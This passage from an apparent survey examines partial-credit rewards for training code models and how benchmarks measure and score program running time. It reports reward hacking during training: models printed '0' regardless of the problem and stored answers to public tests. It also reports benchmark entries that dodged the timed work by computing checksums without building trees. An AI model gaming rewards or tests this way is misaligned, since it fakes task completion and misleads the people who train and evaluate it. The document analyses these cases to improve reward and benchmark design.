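VeRPO adds the weighted score to a binary reward. Wang and colleagues report that VeRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 on six benchmarks by an average of 1.26 points over GRPO with only a binary reward, when the model had one attempt per problem. With up to four attempts and test feedback after each, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces problems, where the score rose from 31.61% to 40.44%.

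VeRPO without its weighted score reached 34.68% on the Codeforces problems, so about a third of that gain came from changes other than partial credit, such as a preference for solving problems in fewer attempts. Adding the plain pass rate raised the score only to 35.75%, while adding the weighted score instead raised it to 40.44%. Training on the plain pass rate with no binary reward scored 29.41%, lower than ordinary binary training.

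### Credit for merely running

Other forms of partial credit reward programs for things besides right answers. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained Qwen3-4B to solve contest problems in Lua, a language in which it was weak. They tried a reward of 1 for programs that passed every test and 0.2 for programs that ended without an error but printed a wrong answer. During training, the models often introduced their answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0" every time.

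Printing "0" can score higher on average than a serious attempt. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds 10% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, and crashes otherwise. If a wrong answer scores 0.2 and a crash scores 0, the attempt averages 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, while printing "0" reliably scores 0.2.

On 105 held-out Codeforces problems, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward had a pass@1 of 24.76%, while two models trained with the partial reward had 13.33% and 15.62%. The difference was smaller on LiveCodeBench problems, where the all-or-nothing model scored 23.00% and the partial-reward models scored 18.57% and 20.16%. Chance could account for much of that difference, because two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58% on LiveCodeBench.

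The same team tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, and models learned to store the answers to those tests in their programs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers prevented such tricks in their open model, which has 14 billion parameters, by rewarding only programs that passed every sampled test.

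These failures do not count directly against the pass rate. A program that always prints "0" has a pass rate of zero unless some of the right answers are 0. But some rewards combine credit for running with credit for passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed, so a program that prints "0" for every input would earn at least 0.6.

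### How far the training results agree

Li, Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that the plain pass rate on its own was generally no better than a binary reward. The two teams got different results from weighting the tests, but their weighting methods differed. Li, Liu and colleagues did not correct for the number of similar tests, and they used the weighted reward in place of the binary reward instead of adding it.

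Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *RefineRL* that is harder to reconcile with these findings. They trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B, partly on revising its own programs, and tested it on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. The model scored 55.21% before training and 55.36% after training with a binary reward. It scored 59.86% when the reward was the share of tests passed before the first failure, and 61.57% when the reward was the square of that share.

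This reward gives A an even larger lead over B than the pass rate does. A passes seven tests before its first failure and scores 0.7² = 0.49, while B passes only one and scores 0.1² = 0.01. A reward can therefore rank some programs badly and still improve a model. But this model learned almost nothing from the binary reward, so partial credit was compared against a weak baseline. The result may resemble the early lead for partial credit in the DeepSeek runs, where the binary reward later did as well.

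The best evidence for partial credit comes from problems that a model cannot solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in an invented programming language. A Qwen3-4B model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. The model made no progress when trained with a binary reward alone. With a pass-rate reward alone, its pass rate rose for about 100 steps, but it still solved fewer than 0.01% of the puzzles. When the team switched from the pass-rate reward to the binary reward, the model solved fewer than 1% for about another 450 steps, then suddenly improved to nearly 100%.

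On a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose slightly but the model never solved one, so the method depends on partial successes leading to a complete solution. The two-stage approach did not help the DeepSeek model, perhaps because that model already solved enough problems for a binary reward to work from the start.

Chance variation between training runs also complicates the comparison. The three Lua runs with the all-or-nothing reward differed by up to 3 points, more than any gap in the table of rewards and more than VeRPO's average gain with one attempt. Small differences between rewards therefore mean little unless each reward is tested in several training runs.

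### From training to ranking finished models

A reward can fail in training and still be useful for comparing finished models. Training changes the model in response to the score, so the model can learn to exploit a small loophole more and more often, as happened with the programs that printed "0". Scoring a finished model doesn't have this effect because the model stays the same. A benchmark also averages over hundreds of problems, so if the score occasionally ranks the worse program higher, those mistakes may cancel out when two models make similar kinds of errors.

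They do not cancel out when the models fail in different ways. Suppose two models each write correct programs half the time, but the first model's failures are all like A and the second's are all like B. On the ten tests of the pair problem, the first model has an average pass rate of 85% and the second 75%. Adding ten more long lists, all of which A fails and seven of which B passes, reverses the ranking without any change to the programs, because the first model's average falls to 67.5% and the second's rises to 80%.

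A benchmark could not use VeRPO's weights as they are. They depend on which tests the model's own programs pass during training, so two models would receive different weights for the same tests. A benchmark would have to calculate one set of weights from a common collection of programs and keep it fixed.

None of these experiments tested whether, among models with similar acceptance rates, those with higher average pass rates are closer to solving the problems they fail. Researchers could test this by giving failed programs from several models to the same repair system and allowing it to change only a few lines. If the pass rate measures closeness, programs with higher pass rates should be easier to repair, and the models that wrote them should gain the most accepted solutions.

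## Measuring running time reliably

The time limit does not distinguish C from D, although C takes 0.40 seconds on the largest test of the pair problem and D takes only 0.10. To credit D for its extra speed, a benchmark has to score the running time itself, which requires much more precise measurement. If a busy machine made C take 0.60 seconds, the verdict would not change, but D would appear to be six times as fast as C instead of four.

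Benchmarks should time only accepted programs, since a wrong program can be very fast. Even among accepted programs, a measured difference may come from the machine or from a shortcut in one of the programs, and tests that are too small may hide a real difference. Reliable timing takes four steps: choosing problems and inputs on which speed can differ, controlling noise, choosing a unit, and inspecting programs that seem too fast.

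### Choosing problems and inputs

On short lists, C and D are almost impossible to tell apart by running time. Based on the step counts given earlier, C would take about 7 milliseconds for 5,000 numbers and D about 2.5, but starting Python usually takes longer than either.

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four benchmarks of code speed can detect differences in speed. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The team ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests for 1,538 tasks. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster on only 94 tasks (6.11%).

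| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task in the benchmark's own paper | Fast solution significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |

Le and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which sorts all 60 running times and checks whether one program's times come earlier in the order than chance would explain. If every pair of solutions were equally fast, about 5% would still pass this test by luck, which is close to the observed 6.11%. The size of the differences is stronger evidence that they are real, because lucky results are nearly always small. Le and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run of the fast solution takes less time than a run of the ordinary one, minus the chance that it takes more. In 92 of the 94 tasks, delta was at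 least 0.474, the usual threshold for a large effect. With 30 independent runs of each program, luck would produce a value that high only about once in 1,538 tasks.

To find out why the other 1,444 tasks showed no significant difference, two members of the team compared the solutions for 308 of them by hand. In 99 tasks, the fast solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of these it was identical to the ordinary one. One "fast" solution in Mercury only reordered some conditions. Mercury takes its fast solutions from the recorded running times of LeetCode submissions, so this one was probably labeled fast because of noise in those records.

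The other 209 tasks had a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests did not show the gain. In one task, the program must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the fast one goes through the pairs and looks up the third number in a hash table. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which make 20 groups of three and 15 pairs. A list of 1,000 numbers would have about 166 million groups of three and about 500,000 pairs.

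The team then had language models write up to ten new tests per task with more demanding inputs. They excluded the 99 tasks without a real improvement and retested the remaining 1,345. Tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed a significant difference in 24% of them, and tests written by GPT-4o in 25%. The team had read only 209 of these tasks by hand, so some of the others probably had no difference to find. But even on those 209, the new tests revealed fewer than half of the expected gains. Either the tests were still too easy or some of the better algorithms made little practical difference.

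Better tests also widened the measured gap between models. With the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote significantly faster code than the ordinary solution on 150 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80. With the new tests, Claude's lead grew from 70 tasks to more than 400.

The ENAMEL result needs some caution because Le and colleagues may have run smaller tests meant for checking correctness. They count 164 tasks and found no list longer than six numbers for the three-number task. *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes its benchmark, ENAMEL, as having 142 problems, with inputs that grow in stages until slower algorithms run out of time, and lists the three-number task among its hard examples. Without ENAMEL, the overall share would still be 6.0%.

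Some problems are unsuitable for timing whatever the input. Qiu and colleagues started from HumanEval's 164 problems and dropped those whose work does not grow with the input, because such programs finish too quickly to time. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, used stricter conditions for EvalPerf. Every correct solution had to execute more than 10,000 processor instructions, roughly what it takes to print "hello world", and the solutions had to fall into at least four speed groups. Only 121 of 563 candidate tasks qualified.

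A large input does not always take long to process. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a number is prime by trying one divisor after another. It finishes almost at once on half of all large numbers, because they are even, and tries every divisor only when the number is prime. Similarly, a simple search for a short text inside a long one is fast on random letters but slow when both texts consist almost entirely of the letter a.

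*Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) describes PerfForge, a set of tests aimed at the weak points of particular programs. They slowed programs by about 1.5 times compared with the original CodeContests tests. The slowdown was 3 times on problems with inputs under one kilobyte, so much of the effect came from the inputs' design rather than their length.

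For PerfArena, Rua and colleagues chose problems using the running times of LeetCode's human users. They began with 1,973 problems and, for each one, obtained the distribution of times for accepted Python submissions. A problem had to pass three filters:

- The median time was at least 10 milliseconds.
- The slow end of the distribution (the 95th percentile) was at least 10 milliseconds above the fast end (the 10th percentile).
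- The times covered at least 15 of the intervals in LeetCode's chart, so that the percentiles were not too coarse.

They also removed problems that LeetCode could not time reliably, which left 886. Of these, 22 were open only to paying users. They sorted the other 864 by the ratio of running times at the slow end to those at the fast end, and kept the top 33 at each of LeetCode's three difficulty levels, 99 in all. A ratio is better than a difference here because it does not depend on how many tests a problem has.

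This selection makes differences between models easier to detect, but also larger than they would be on ordinary problems. The 1.6-fold gap between the slowest and fastest models applies to 99 problems chosen for their wide spread in running times. The spread also depends on the language. On a typical problem, the slowest correct Python solution took 2.12 times as long as the fastest, compared with 1.75 times in C#.

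Timing every program on every test would have taken too long, so Rua and colleagues grouped tests that put similar demands on the processor and kept one from each group, plus the test that used the most energy. This cut about 8,000 tests to 501, usually five per problem. In a check on 20 combinations of problem and language, using the smaller set changed which program was faster in 1.5% of pairs.

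A benchmark builder can check the selection of tasks by timing a known slow solution against a known fast one for each task. *PerfCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for optimizing code, keeps a task only if its reference solution beats the baseline under the benchmark's own timing procedure. This rule and other filters, including one for unstable timings, reduced more than 8,000 tasks to 1,854.

### Controlling noise

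Timing a program against itself shows how noisy a setup is. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) reports such a test on 500 pairs of identical programs. The ratio of the two times should have been 1 for each pair, but according to Rua and colleagues it averaged 1.12, a false 12% speedup. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *COFFE*, a benchmark of code speed, that two measurements of the same code differed by a factor of up to 1.91.

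Timings from contest sites are no more reliable. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode's judge five times. A program's slowest reading was typically 1.26 times its fastest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. Noise of this size can hide a 10% difference between two programs, and at its worst it could make D look slower than C. PerfArena therefore uses LeetCode's verdicts on these problems but not its times.

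The team measured running times on a dedicated computer that ran one program at a time, and did not start a measurement while any processor core was more than 60% busy. They compiled every program in advance with fixed settings, so the measurements excluded compilation time. They compared two programs only if both solved the same problem in the same language.

Starting a program can distort the result too. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* came with a timing tool that launched a new process for each program and included the launch in its time. *FasterPy* (2025) compares this tool with one that starts the clock inside a running process, just before the program's code. Each tool timed 752 correct Python programs three times, in a new random order each time. The rankings from different rounds agreed on about 48% of pairs with the original tool, which is no better than chance, and on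 99% with the new one. The programs must have run very quickly for launch times to hide the differences between them, which is another reason to use demanding inputs.

Some languages, including Java and C#, also compile parts of a program while it runs, so the first few calls are slower than later ones. On the LeetCode problems, PerfArena's timing program calls each solution repeatedly for a 0.45-second warm-up, then counts the calls it completes in the next 1.05 seconds. Dividing the time by the number of calls gives the time per call, even if a call takes only microseconds. When the team tripled both periods, the time per call typically changed by 0.8%. In C# it fell by 3.1%, so the standard warm-up was slightly too short for that language.

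Warm-up makes the measurements steadier but leaves out startup time. That time matters for a contest program, which starts again for each test, but matters less for a function in a web server, which may run millions of times. PerfArena's other competition, a set of ten heavier programs, launches a new process for every run and includes startup in the measured time. The team discards only one initial run, which loads the files into memory.

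The remaining noise shrinks with repetition. For n runs of one program, the 95% margin of error for the average time is

margin = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the runs as a percentage of their average, and t is a constant that depends on n (2.45 for seven runs). In PerfArena, s was typically 1.3% on the LeetCode problems, so seven runs gave a margin of 1.2%. The difference between two programs contains the noise of both, which makes its margin √2 times as large, or 1.7%. Rua and colleagues count any smaller difference as a tie. If D took 0.100 seconds and another program 0.101, they would tie. On a noisier machine with s at 10%, the margin for one program would be about 9% with seven runs and still almost 4% with 30.

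The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a benchmark times all the runs of C and then all the runs of D while the processor gradually heats up and slows down, D will look slower than it is, however many runs there are. Alternating between the programs or shuffling the order of the runs spreads the slowdown over both.

A single interrupted run can also distort the average. Suppose five runs of D take 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.30 seconds. The average is 0.142 seconds, well above what D normally needs. Peng and colleagues make 12 measurements and drop the highest and lowest before averaging. Qiu and colleagues use the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which averages every possible pair of runs (including each run with itself) and takes the median of the results. For these five runs, the estimate is 0.105 seconds.

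A significant difference in running time may still be too small to matter. If one program takes 0.100 seconds on every run and another takes 0.101, Cliff's delta has its highest possible value, 1, because the first program is faster in every comparison. Cliff's delta measures how consistently a program is faster, not by how much, so a benchmark should also report the ratio of the times. In the tasks where Le and colleagues found a significant gain, the average gain ranged from 6.6% to 27.1% across benchmarks.

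Testing many pairs of models produces false alarms. PerfArena's 13 models make 78 pairs, and if all the models were equally fast, about four pairs would pass a 5% test by chance. Rua and colleagues use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They also use bootstrapping, as *SpecCoder* does, because extra timing runs cannot remove the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Extra runs also don't show how much a model's programs vary from one sample to the next, which PerfArena did not measure.

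A program accepted by the judge may still run too long on the larger inputs used for timing. If the benchmark stops it after 20 seconds, its true running time could be anything above that. As Qiu and colleagues point out, recording 20 seconds would make the program look faster than it is. The benchmark should record that the program exceeded the limit, and the scoring rule should define how that affects the score.

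### Seconds or instructions

Wall-clock time is the time from the start to the end of a run, including any waiting. Processor time counts only the time that processor cores spend on the program. It is less sensitive to other activity on the machine, but it adds up the time from all cores, so a program that keeps two cores busy for one second uses two seconds of processor time.

Some benchmarks count instructions instead, the elementary operations that the processor executes. Peng and colleagues base their case for this on a standard equation:

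processor time = number of instructions × clock cycles per instruction × length of a clock cycle

They argue that the last two factors depend on the machine, so only the number of instructions reflects the program itself. The instruction count was also far more stable when they measured the same programs repeatedly. It varied by at most 0.005%, while the running times had a standard deviation of 2.4% to 5.7% of their mean. Across four sets of problems, the correlation between instruction count and running time was between 0.96 and 1.

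The high correlation does not show that instruction counts predict which of two similar programs runs faster. A program that executes a thousand times as many instructions as another will almost certainly take longer, and a few such differences are enough to produce a correlation near 1.

The number of cycles per instruction depends on the program as well as the machine. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a program that often needs data that isn't in the cache has to wait. Suppose two programs each execute a billion instructions on a 3-gigahertz processor. One reads its data in order, averages half a cycle per instruction and finishes in 0.17 seconds. The other jumps around in memory, averages two cycles and takes 0.67 seconds, four times as long for the same number of instructions. *HPCCFA* (2026), which uses processor counters to check that software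 has run as intended, notes that cache hits and misses can differ between runs of the same code while the number of completed instructions stays the same. Instruction counts are stable partly because they leave out these memory effects.

Instruction counts also don't reflect the time saved by parallel work. A program that splits its task evenly between two cores may finish in half the time, but it executes at least as many instructions as it would on one core. Rua and colleagues found that the fastest solutions to their heavier programs often drew more power, for example because they used both cores.

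Measuring speedup in instructions rather than time can change a ranking. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* reports how much three versions of the open model CodeLlama 13B, which differed in their training examples, sped up existing programs. In the table, a value of 2 would mean half as many instructions or half the time, and a value below 1 means the programs got slower.

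| Training examples | Original tests, instructions | Original tests, time | PerfForge tests, instructions | PerfForge tests, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for quality | 1.32 | 0.93 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| Labelled with a target speed | 1.98 | 1.13 | 1.99 | 1.29 |
| All available | 1.21 | 1.32 | 3.01 | 1.38 |

On the original tests, the version trained on all the examples ranks last by instruction count and first by running time. On the more demanding PerfForge tests, the three versions rank in the same order by either measure. The comparison covers only three models, but it suggests that the choice of measure matters less when the inputs require more computation.

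Another option is to time programs in a simulator. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* uses gem5, which imitates a processor in detail and gives the same time whenever it runs the same program. Unlike an instruction count, a simulated time can reflect memory delays, but it applies only to the imitated processor. The paper's dataset is also limited to C++.

For ordinary contest programs that use a single core, processor time on an otherwise idle machine is a sensible main measure, with the instruction count as a check. If D is 10% faster than another program but executes more instructions, D may use memory better, or the timing may be wrong. A benchmark meant to reward parallel programs has to use wall-clock time.

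### Inspecting programs that are too fast

A program can also be fast because it avoids the work that the benchmark is designed to time. Rua and colleagues review any accepted program that runs at least twice as fast as the median of the other solutions to the same problem in the same language. They found five shortcuts this way among their ten heavier programs.

The team excluded five programs from the speed rankings but still counted them as correct. One was a Python program by Claude Opus 5.5 that simulated the motion of planets. It compiled code written in C, a much faster language, and called it from Python, which made it 64 times as fast as the next fastest Python solution. The other four, by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.5, were for a task that requires building many tree structures and printing a checksum for them. These programs calculated the checksums from a formula without building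 any trees, and ran 22 to 262 times as fast as the fastest program that built them.

Whether a formula is a shortcut depends on the task. In a contest, the goal is often to find a formula that replaces a long calculation, and D beats A because it avoids comparing every pair. The tree task measures how quickly a program can build trees, so skipping them defeats its purpose. If a benchmark requires a particular method or forbids calling other languages, its designers should include that rule in the instructions to the model.

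Repeated timing can make a program look faster than it is if the program stores earlier results for reuse. When the timing program calls such a solution thousands of times with the same input, only the first call does the calculation and the rest look up the answer. On one problem, a Java solution appeared to take 31 nanoseconds per call, while a C++ solution took 2,500 nanoseconds, about 80 times as long.

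Rua and colleagues searched all 8,720 accepted solutions to the LeetCode problems and found 31, on three problems, that stored results between calls. Their review rule had caught only 13. On one of the problems, most of the Java and C# solutions stored results, so the median was also fast and none of them stood out. The team reran 30 of the 31 with a fresh copy of the solution for every call, and they typically became 30 times slower. Other solutions to the same problems slowed by about 1%. The overall ranking of models barely changed because only three of the 99 problems were affected, but rankings on a smaller benchmark might change more.

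A fresh copy does not clear results that a program stores outside the copied object. Starting a new process for each measurement clears them, but the measured time then includes the startup time unless it is subtracted. Compilers can cause a similar problem by removing calculations whose results are never used. PerfArena's timing program prevents this by combining all the results into a checksum.

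Finally, a program can pass the judge's tests but fail on the larger inputs used for timing. Rua and colleagues had checked the ten heavier programs only on small inputs, so they ran all 735 accepted solutions again at full size and compared the outputs with those of a reference solution. Two failed, both planet simulations by Grok 4.6 that put Jupiter in slightly the wrong place. The error was too small to notice at first but exceeded the allowed tolerance after 15 million steps.

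## Turning running times into a model's score

Once the running times are reliable, a benchmark has to combine them into one score for each model. Averaging the seconds works badly because the longest-running problems dominate the average. Suppose one model's programs take 0.10 seconds on the pair problem and 10 seconds on another problem, while a second model's programs take 0.40 and 9.5 seconds. The first model's programs are four times as fast on the pair problem and only about 5% slower on the other, but their average time is worse (5.05 seconds versus 4.95).

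Benchmarks therefore compare each program with other programs for the same problem. The main formulas differ in which programs they use for comparison and how they treat programs that fail.

### Speed relative to a reference solution

The simplest score is a program's running time divided by that of a reference solution. If the reference is the fastest known solution to the pair problem, which takes 0.05 seconds, C has a ratio of 8 and D a ratio of 2. Many papers invert this ratio and call it the speedup, which is 0.125 for C and 0.5 for D.

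The plain average gives inconsistent results for such numbers. The two ratios average 5, but the two speedups average 0.31, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.2. The geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root, avoids this. It gives 4 for the ratios and its reciprocal, 0.25, for the speedups. Rua and colleagues use it for PerfArena.

A runtime ratio depends on how fast the reference solution is. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the human-written solutions in the EffiBench benchmark. But human-written solutions can be slow too. For ENAMEL, Qiu and colleagues had an expert write the fastest solution they could to each problem, and gave these solutions a score of 1. The solutions that came with HumanEval scored 0.455, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.454. GPT-4 would therefore look about average if it were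 compared with the original solutions, even though it does poorly against the expert's.

PerfArena's reference for each problem and language is the fastest accepted program that any of the 13 models wrote, not a human solution. Even the fastest model, gpt-6-astra, averages 1.73 times the reference, because each of its programs is compared with the best of 13 attempts. Rua and colleagues keep these references fixed when they add a model, so the older models' ratios do not change.

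### Mercury's Beyond score

Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, compared each program with a range of human solutions. Their benchmark has 256 LeetCode problems with an average of 18.4 human solutions each. A program that takes t seconds scores

position = (slowest − t) / (slowest − fastest)

where "slowest" and "fastest" are the times of the slowest and fastest human solutions. A program slower than all of them scores 0, and one faster than all of them scores 1. A program that fails any test also scores 0. The model's score, called Beyond, is the average over all problems and samples.

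Suppose the known solutions to the pair problem take between 0.05 and 0.80 seconds. C scores (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.53, and D scores 0.93.

If a machine runs every program half as fast, all the times double and the programs' positions relative to each other stay the same. Du and colleagues therefore time the human solutions on the same machine as the model's programs. When they limited the programs to half or a quarter of a processor core, the scores of two models remained consistent.

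The formula measures where a program's time falls between the fastest and slowest known solutions, although Du and colleagues describe the position as a percentile, the share of human solutions that a program outruns. Suppose the five known solutions take 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.80 seconds. D, at 0.10 seconds, is faster than only one of the five, so its percentile is 20%, while its position is still 0.93. The two agree only if the solutions' times are spread evenly between the extremes, an assumption that Du and colleagues list among their limitations. EvalPerf scores a program by rank, as the percentage of reference solutions it outruns, according to *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025).

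Because the formula uses only the two extreme times, one very slow human solution can raise every score. If the slowest solution took 8 seconds instead of 0.80, C would score 0.96 and D 0.99, and the difference between them would almost disappear. Model developers still use Beyond, for example in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

### Linear or logarithmic scale

Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, found this problem in 1,000 data-science tasks. The slowest correct solution to a typical task took 14.5 times as long as the fastest, and on a tenth of the tasks it took at least 522 times as long. On Mercury's linear scale, 46.6% of correct solutions scored above 0.95. If the slowest solution to a task took 522 times as long as the fastest, a program that took ten times as long as the fastest would score 0.98.

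They therefore replaced the times with their logarithms:

position = (log slowest − log t) / (log slowest − log fastest)

The ten-times-slower program now scores 0.63, and the median score in the benchmark is 0.74. For the pair problem, the slowest known solution takes 16 times as long as the fastest, a gap of four doublings. C is one doubling faster than the slowest solution and D is three doublings faster, so C scores 1/4 and D scores 3/4.

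| Program | Result | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Time limit exceeded | 0 | 0 |
| B | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.40 s | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.10 s | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Mean, failures counted as 0 | | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Mean, accepted programs only | | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The same four programs can score from 0.25 to 0.73, depending on the scale and the treatment of failures. A published efficiency score therefore means little unless both are reported with it.

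On the linear scale, the gain in score depends on the number of seconds saved, so going from 0.80 to 0.40 seconds adds 0.53 points, while going from 0.10 to 0.05 adds only 0.07. On the logarithmic scale, the gain depends on the ratio between the two times, so each of these changes adds 0.25.

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale can change which model ranks first. Suppose that for each of two problems, the known solutions take from 0.05 to 0.80 seconds. One model takes 0.05 seconds on the first problem and 0.70 on the second, and another takes 0.20 on both. The consistent model scores higher on the linear scale (0.80 to 0.57) but lower on the logarithmic one (0.50 to 0.52). The logarithmic scale is more natural for contest problems, where a better algorithm usually cuts the time by some factor. The linear scale suits someone who cares about total computing time.

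Logarithmic scores are more sensitive to fixed overhead than linear scores. If every measured time included another 0.05 seconds for starting Python, the linear scores would not change, but C's logarithmic score would rise to 0.30 and D's to 0.81.

Gong and colleagues take the fastest and slowest times from the solutions of the 16 models they tested, plus one human solution per task. A new model can therefore change the existing scores. If a new model wrote a 0.025-second program for the pair problem, C's score would drop from 0.25 to 0.20 and D's from 0.75 to 0.60, so Gong and colleagues tell researchers who add a model to recalculate the scores of all the others.

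### ENAMEL's eff@k

When the judge stops a program at the time limit, its true running time is unknown, so Qiu and colleagues designed a score that does not need it. ENAMEL's increasingly large tests form several levels, all with the same time limit, T. An additional level of small but tricky inputs comes first, and a program that fails it scores 0. On every later level, the score is

level score = (T − t) / (T − t*), or 0 if t is T or more

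where t is the program's slowest time on that level and t* is the reference solution's. The score falls to 0 exactly at the time limit, so it makes no difference how much longer the program would have run. After a timeout, the judge skips the remaining levels and counts them as 0. The program's score is a weighted average over the levels.

Suppose the pair problem has two equally weighted levels, with lists of 5,000 and 200,000 numbers, and T is 2 seconds. The reference takes 0.05 seconds on the long lists and almost no time on the short ones.

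- A takes 1.25 seconds on the short lists, which earns 0.38, and times out on the long ones. Its score is 0.19.
- B gives wrong answers on the first tests and scores 0.
- C earns almost 1 on the short lists and 0.82 on the long ones, for a score of 0.91.
- D earns almost 1 and 0.97, for a score of 0.99.

A gets some credit here, although a contest judge would reject it. ENAMEL's pass@k also counts A as correct because A passes the first level, so it is not an acceptance rate in the contest sense.

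C scores 0.91 even though it takes eight times as long as the reference, because the time limit is generous. The formula for each level is Mercury's linear scale with the time limit in place of the slowest human solution, so the limit affects this score as much as the slowest solution affects Mercury's. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, C would score 0.22 on the long lists and D would score 0.89. Qiu and colleagues set the limit for each problem at a fixed multiple of the reference's slowest time. *LLM4EFFI* (2025) points out that a program faster than the reference can score above 1.

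To extend pass@k to these scores, Qiu and colleagues define eff@k as the expected score of the best of k samples. They estimate it from n samples by sorting the scores from lowest to highest, e₁ to eₙ, and calculating

eff@k = the sum, for r from k to n, of C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) × eᵣ

The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples in which the sample ranked r is the best. For the pair problem with k = 2, D is the best in three of the six pairs, C in two and A in one. This gives eff@2 = (3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.91 + 0.19) / 6 = 0.83, while eff@1 is the average of the scores, 0.52. If every score were 0 or 1, the formula would reduce to the one for pass@k. Like that formula, it gives the right value on average, and its variance is at most k/n of the variance from drawing only k samples.

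Models can rank differently at different values of k. Llama 3 70B had a higher eff@1 than Mixtral 8x22B (0.438 to 0.407), but Mixtral had a much higher eff@100 (0.704 to 0.575). Mixtral's pass@100 was closer to Llama's (92.3% to 88.0%), so most of its lead in eff@100 came from finding faster programs rather than solving more problems.

### COFFE's instruction-count score

Peng and colleagues also start from pass@k but keep a yes-or-no result. In COFFE, a sample counts only if it is correct and executes fewer processor instructions than the best known solution. If f of n samples meet both conditions,

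efficient@k = 1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

If instruction counts were proportional to running time, neither C nor D would be faster than the 0.05-second solution, and efficient@k would be 0 for every k. If the best known solution instead took 0.20 seconds, only D would be faster, making efficient@1 0.25 and efficient@2 0.50. The score needs no scale, and a very slow program cannot distort it, but it doesn't measure how much faster a program is, so D would get the same credit at 0.19 seconds as at 0.01.

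Llama 3.1 had the highest efficient@1 on complete programs, 46.5%, with a pass@1 of 89.1%. Peng and colleagues also report an average speedup over the best known solution, measured by instruction count. It was above 1 for every model on single-function tasks, but for only three models on complete programs. They conclude that efficient complete programs are harder for models to write. However, the reference solutions also differ, because a complete program is compared with the best of 67 solutions on average, and a function with the only known solution.

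Their speedups also show why a benchmark should explain how it averages them. DeepSeek V2 has a speedup of 0.18 on complete programs, yet 46% of its correct programs beat the best known solution. Each of those programs has a speedup above 1, so a plain average over all its correct programs would be at least 0.46. The published figure must come from a different calculation, perhaps a ratio of total instruction counts, which a few very slow programs would dominate.

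### Counting failures as zero or leaving them out

Beyond, eff@k and efficient@k all give a wrong program 0, while average ratios and speedups usually leave failures out. Peng and colleagues argue for a combined score because separate ones make it hard to compare a model that writes many correct but slow programs with one that writes a few fast ones. But a combined score does not show which kind of model it describes. Beyond, for instance, is a product:

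Beyond = acceptance rate × average position of the accepted programs

A model gets 0.5 if the judge accepts all its programs and each scores 0.5 for speed, or if the judge accepts only half of them and those run as fast as the fastest known solution.

A model's acceptance rate can affect its Beyond score more than the speed of its accepted programs. Du and colleagues' results for ten models, before further training, imply acceptance rates from 37% to 67%, while the average position of the accepted programs ranged only from 0.72 to 0.80. Most of the differences in Beyond therefore came from correctness. Speed changed the order only when scores were close. For example, StarCoder2-15B scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-Coder-33B (49.2% to 48.5%) with fewer accepted programs (62% to 67%), because those programs had a better average position (0.80 to 0.72).

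Leaving failures out removes correctness from the score, but it also means each model is scored on a different set of problems. Suppose model X solves an easy problem in 1.1 times the reference time and a hard one in 2.0 times. Model Y solves only the easy problem, in 1.2 times the reference time.

| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | Geometric mean of solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
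| Y | 1.2 | Failed | 1.20 |

Y appears faster, although X is faster on the only problem both solved. X's average is worse only because X also solved the hard problem.

The two approaches can rank models in opposite orders. In Peng and colleagues' results for complete programs, Mixtral had the highest speedup, 1.43, compared with 1.11 for GPT-4o, but it solved only 22.9% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 90.8%. On efficient@1, which counts failures, GPT-4o scored 43.0% and Mixtral 8.5%.

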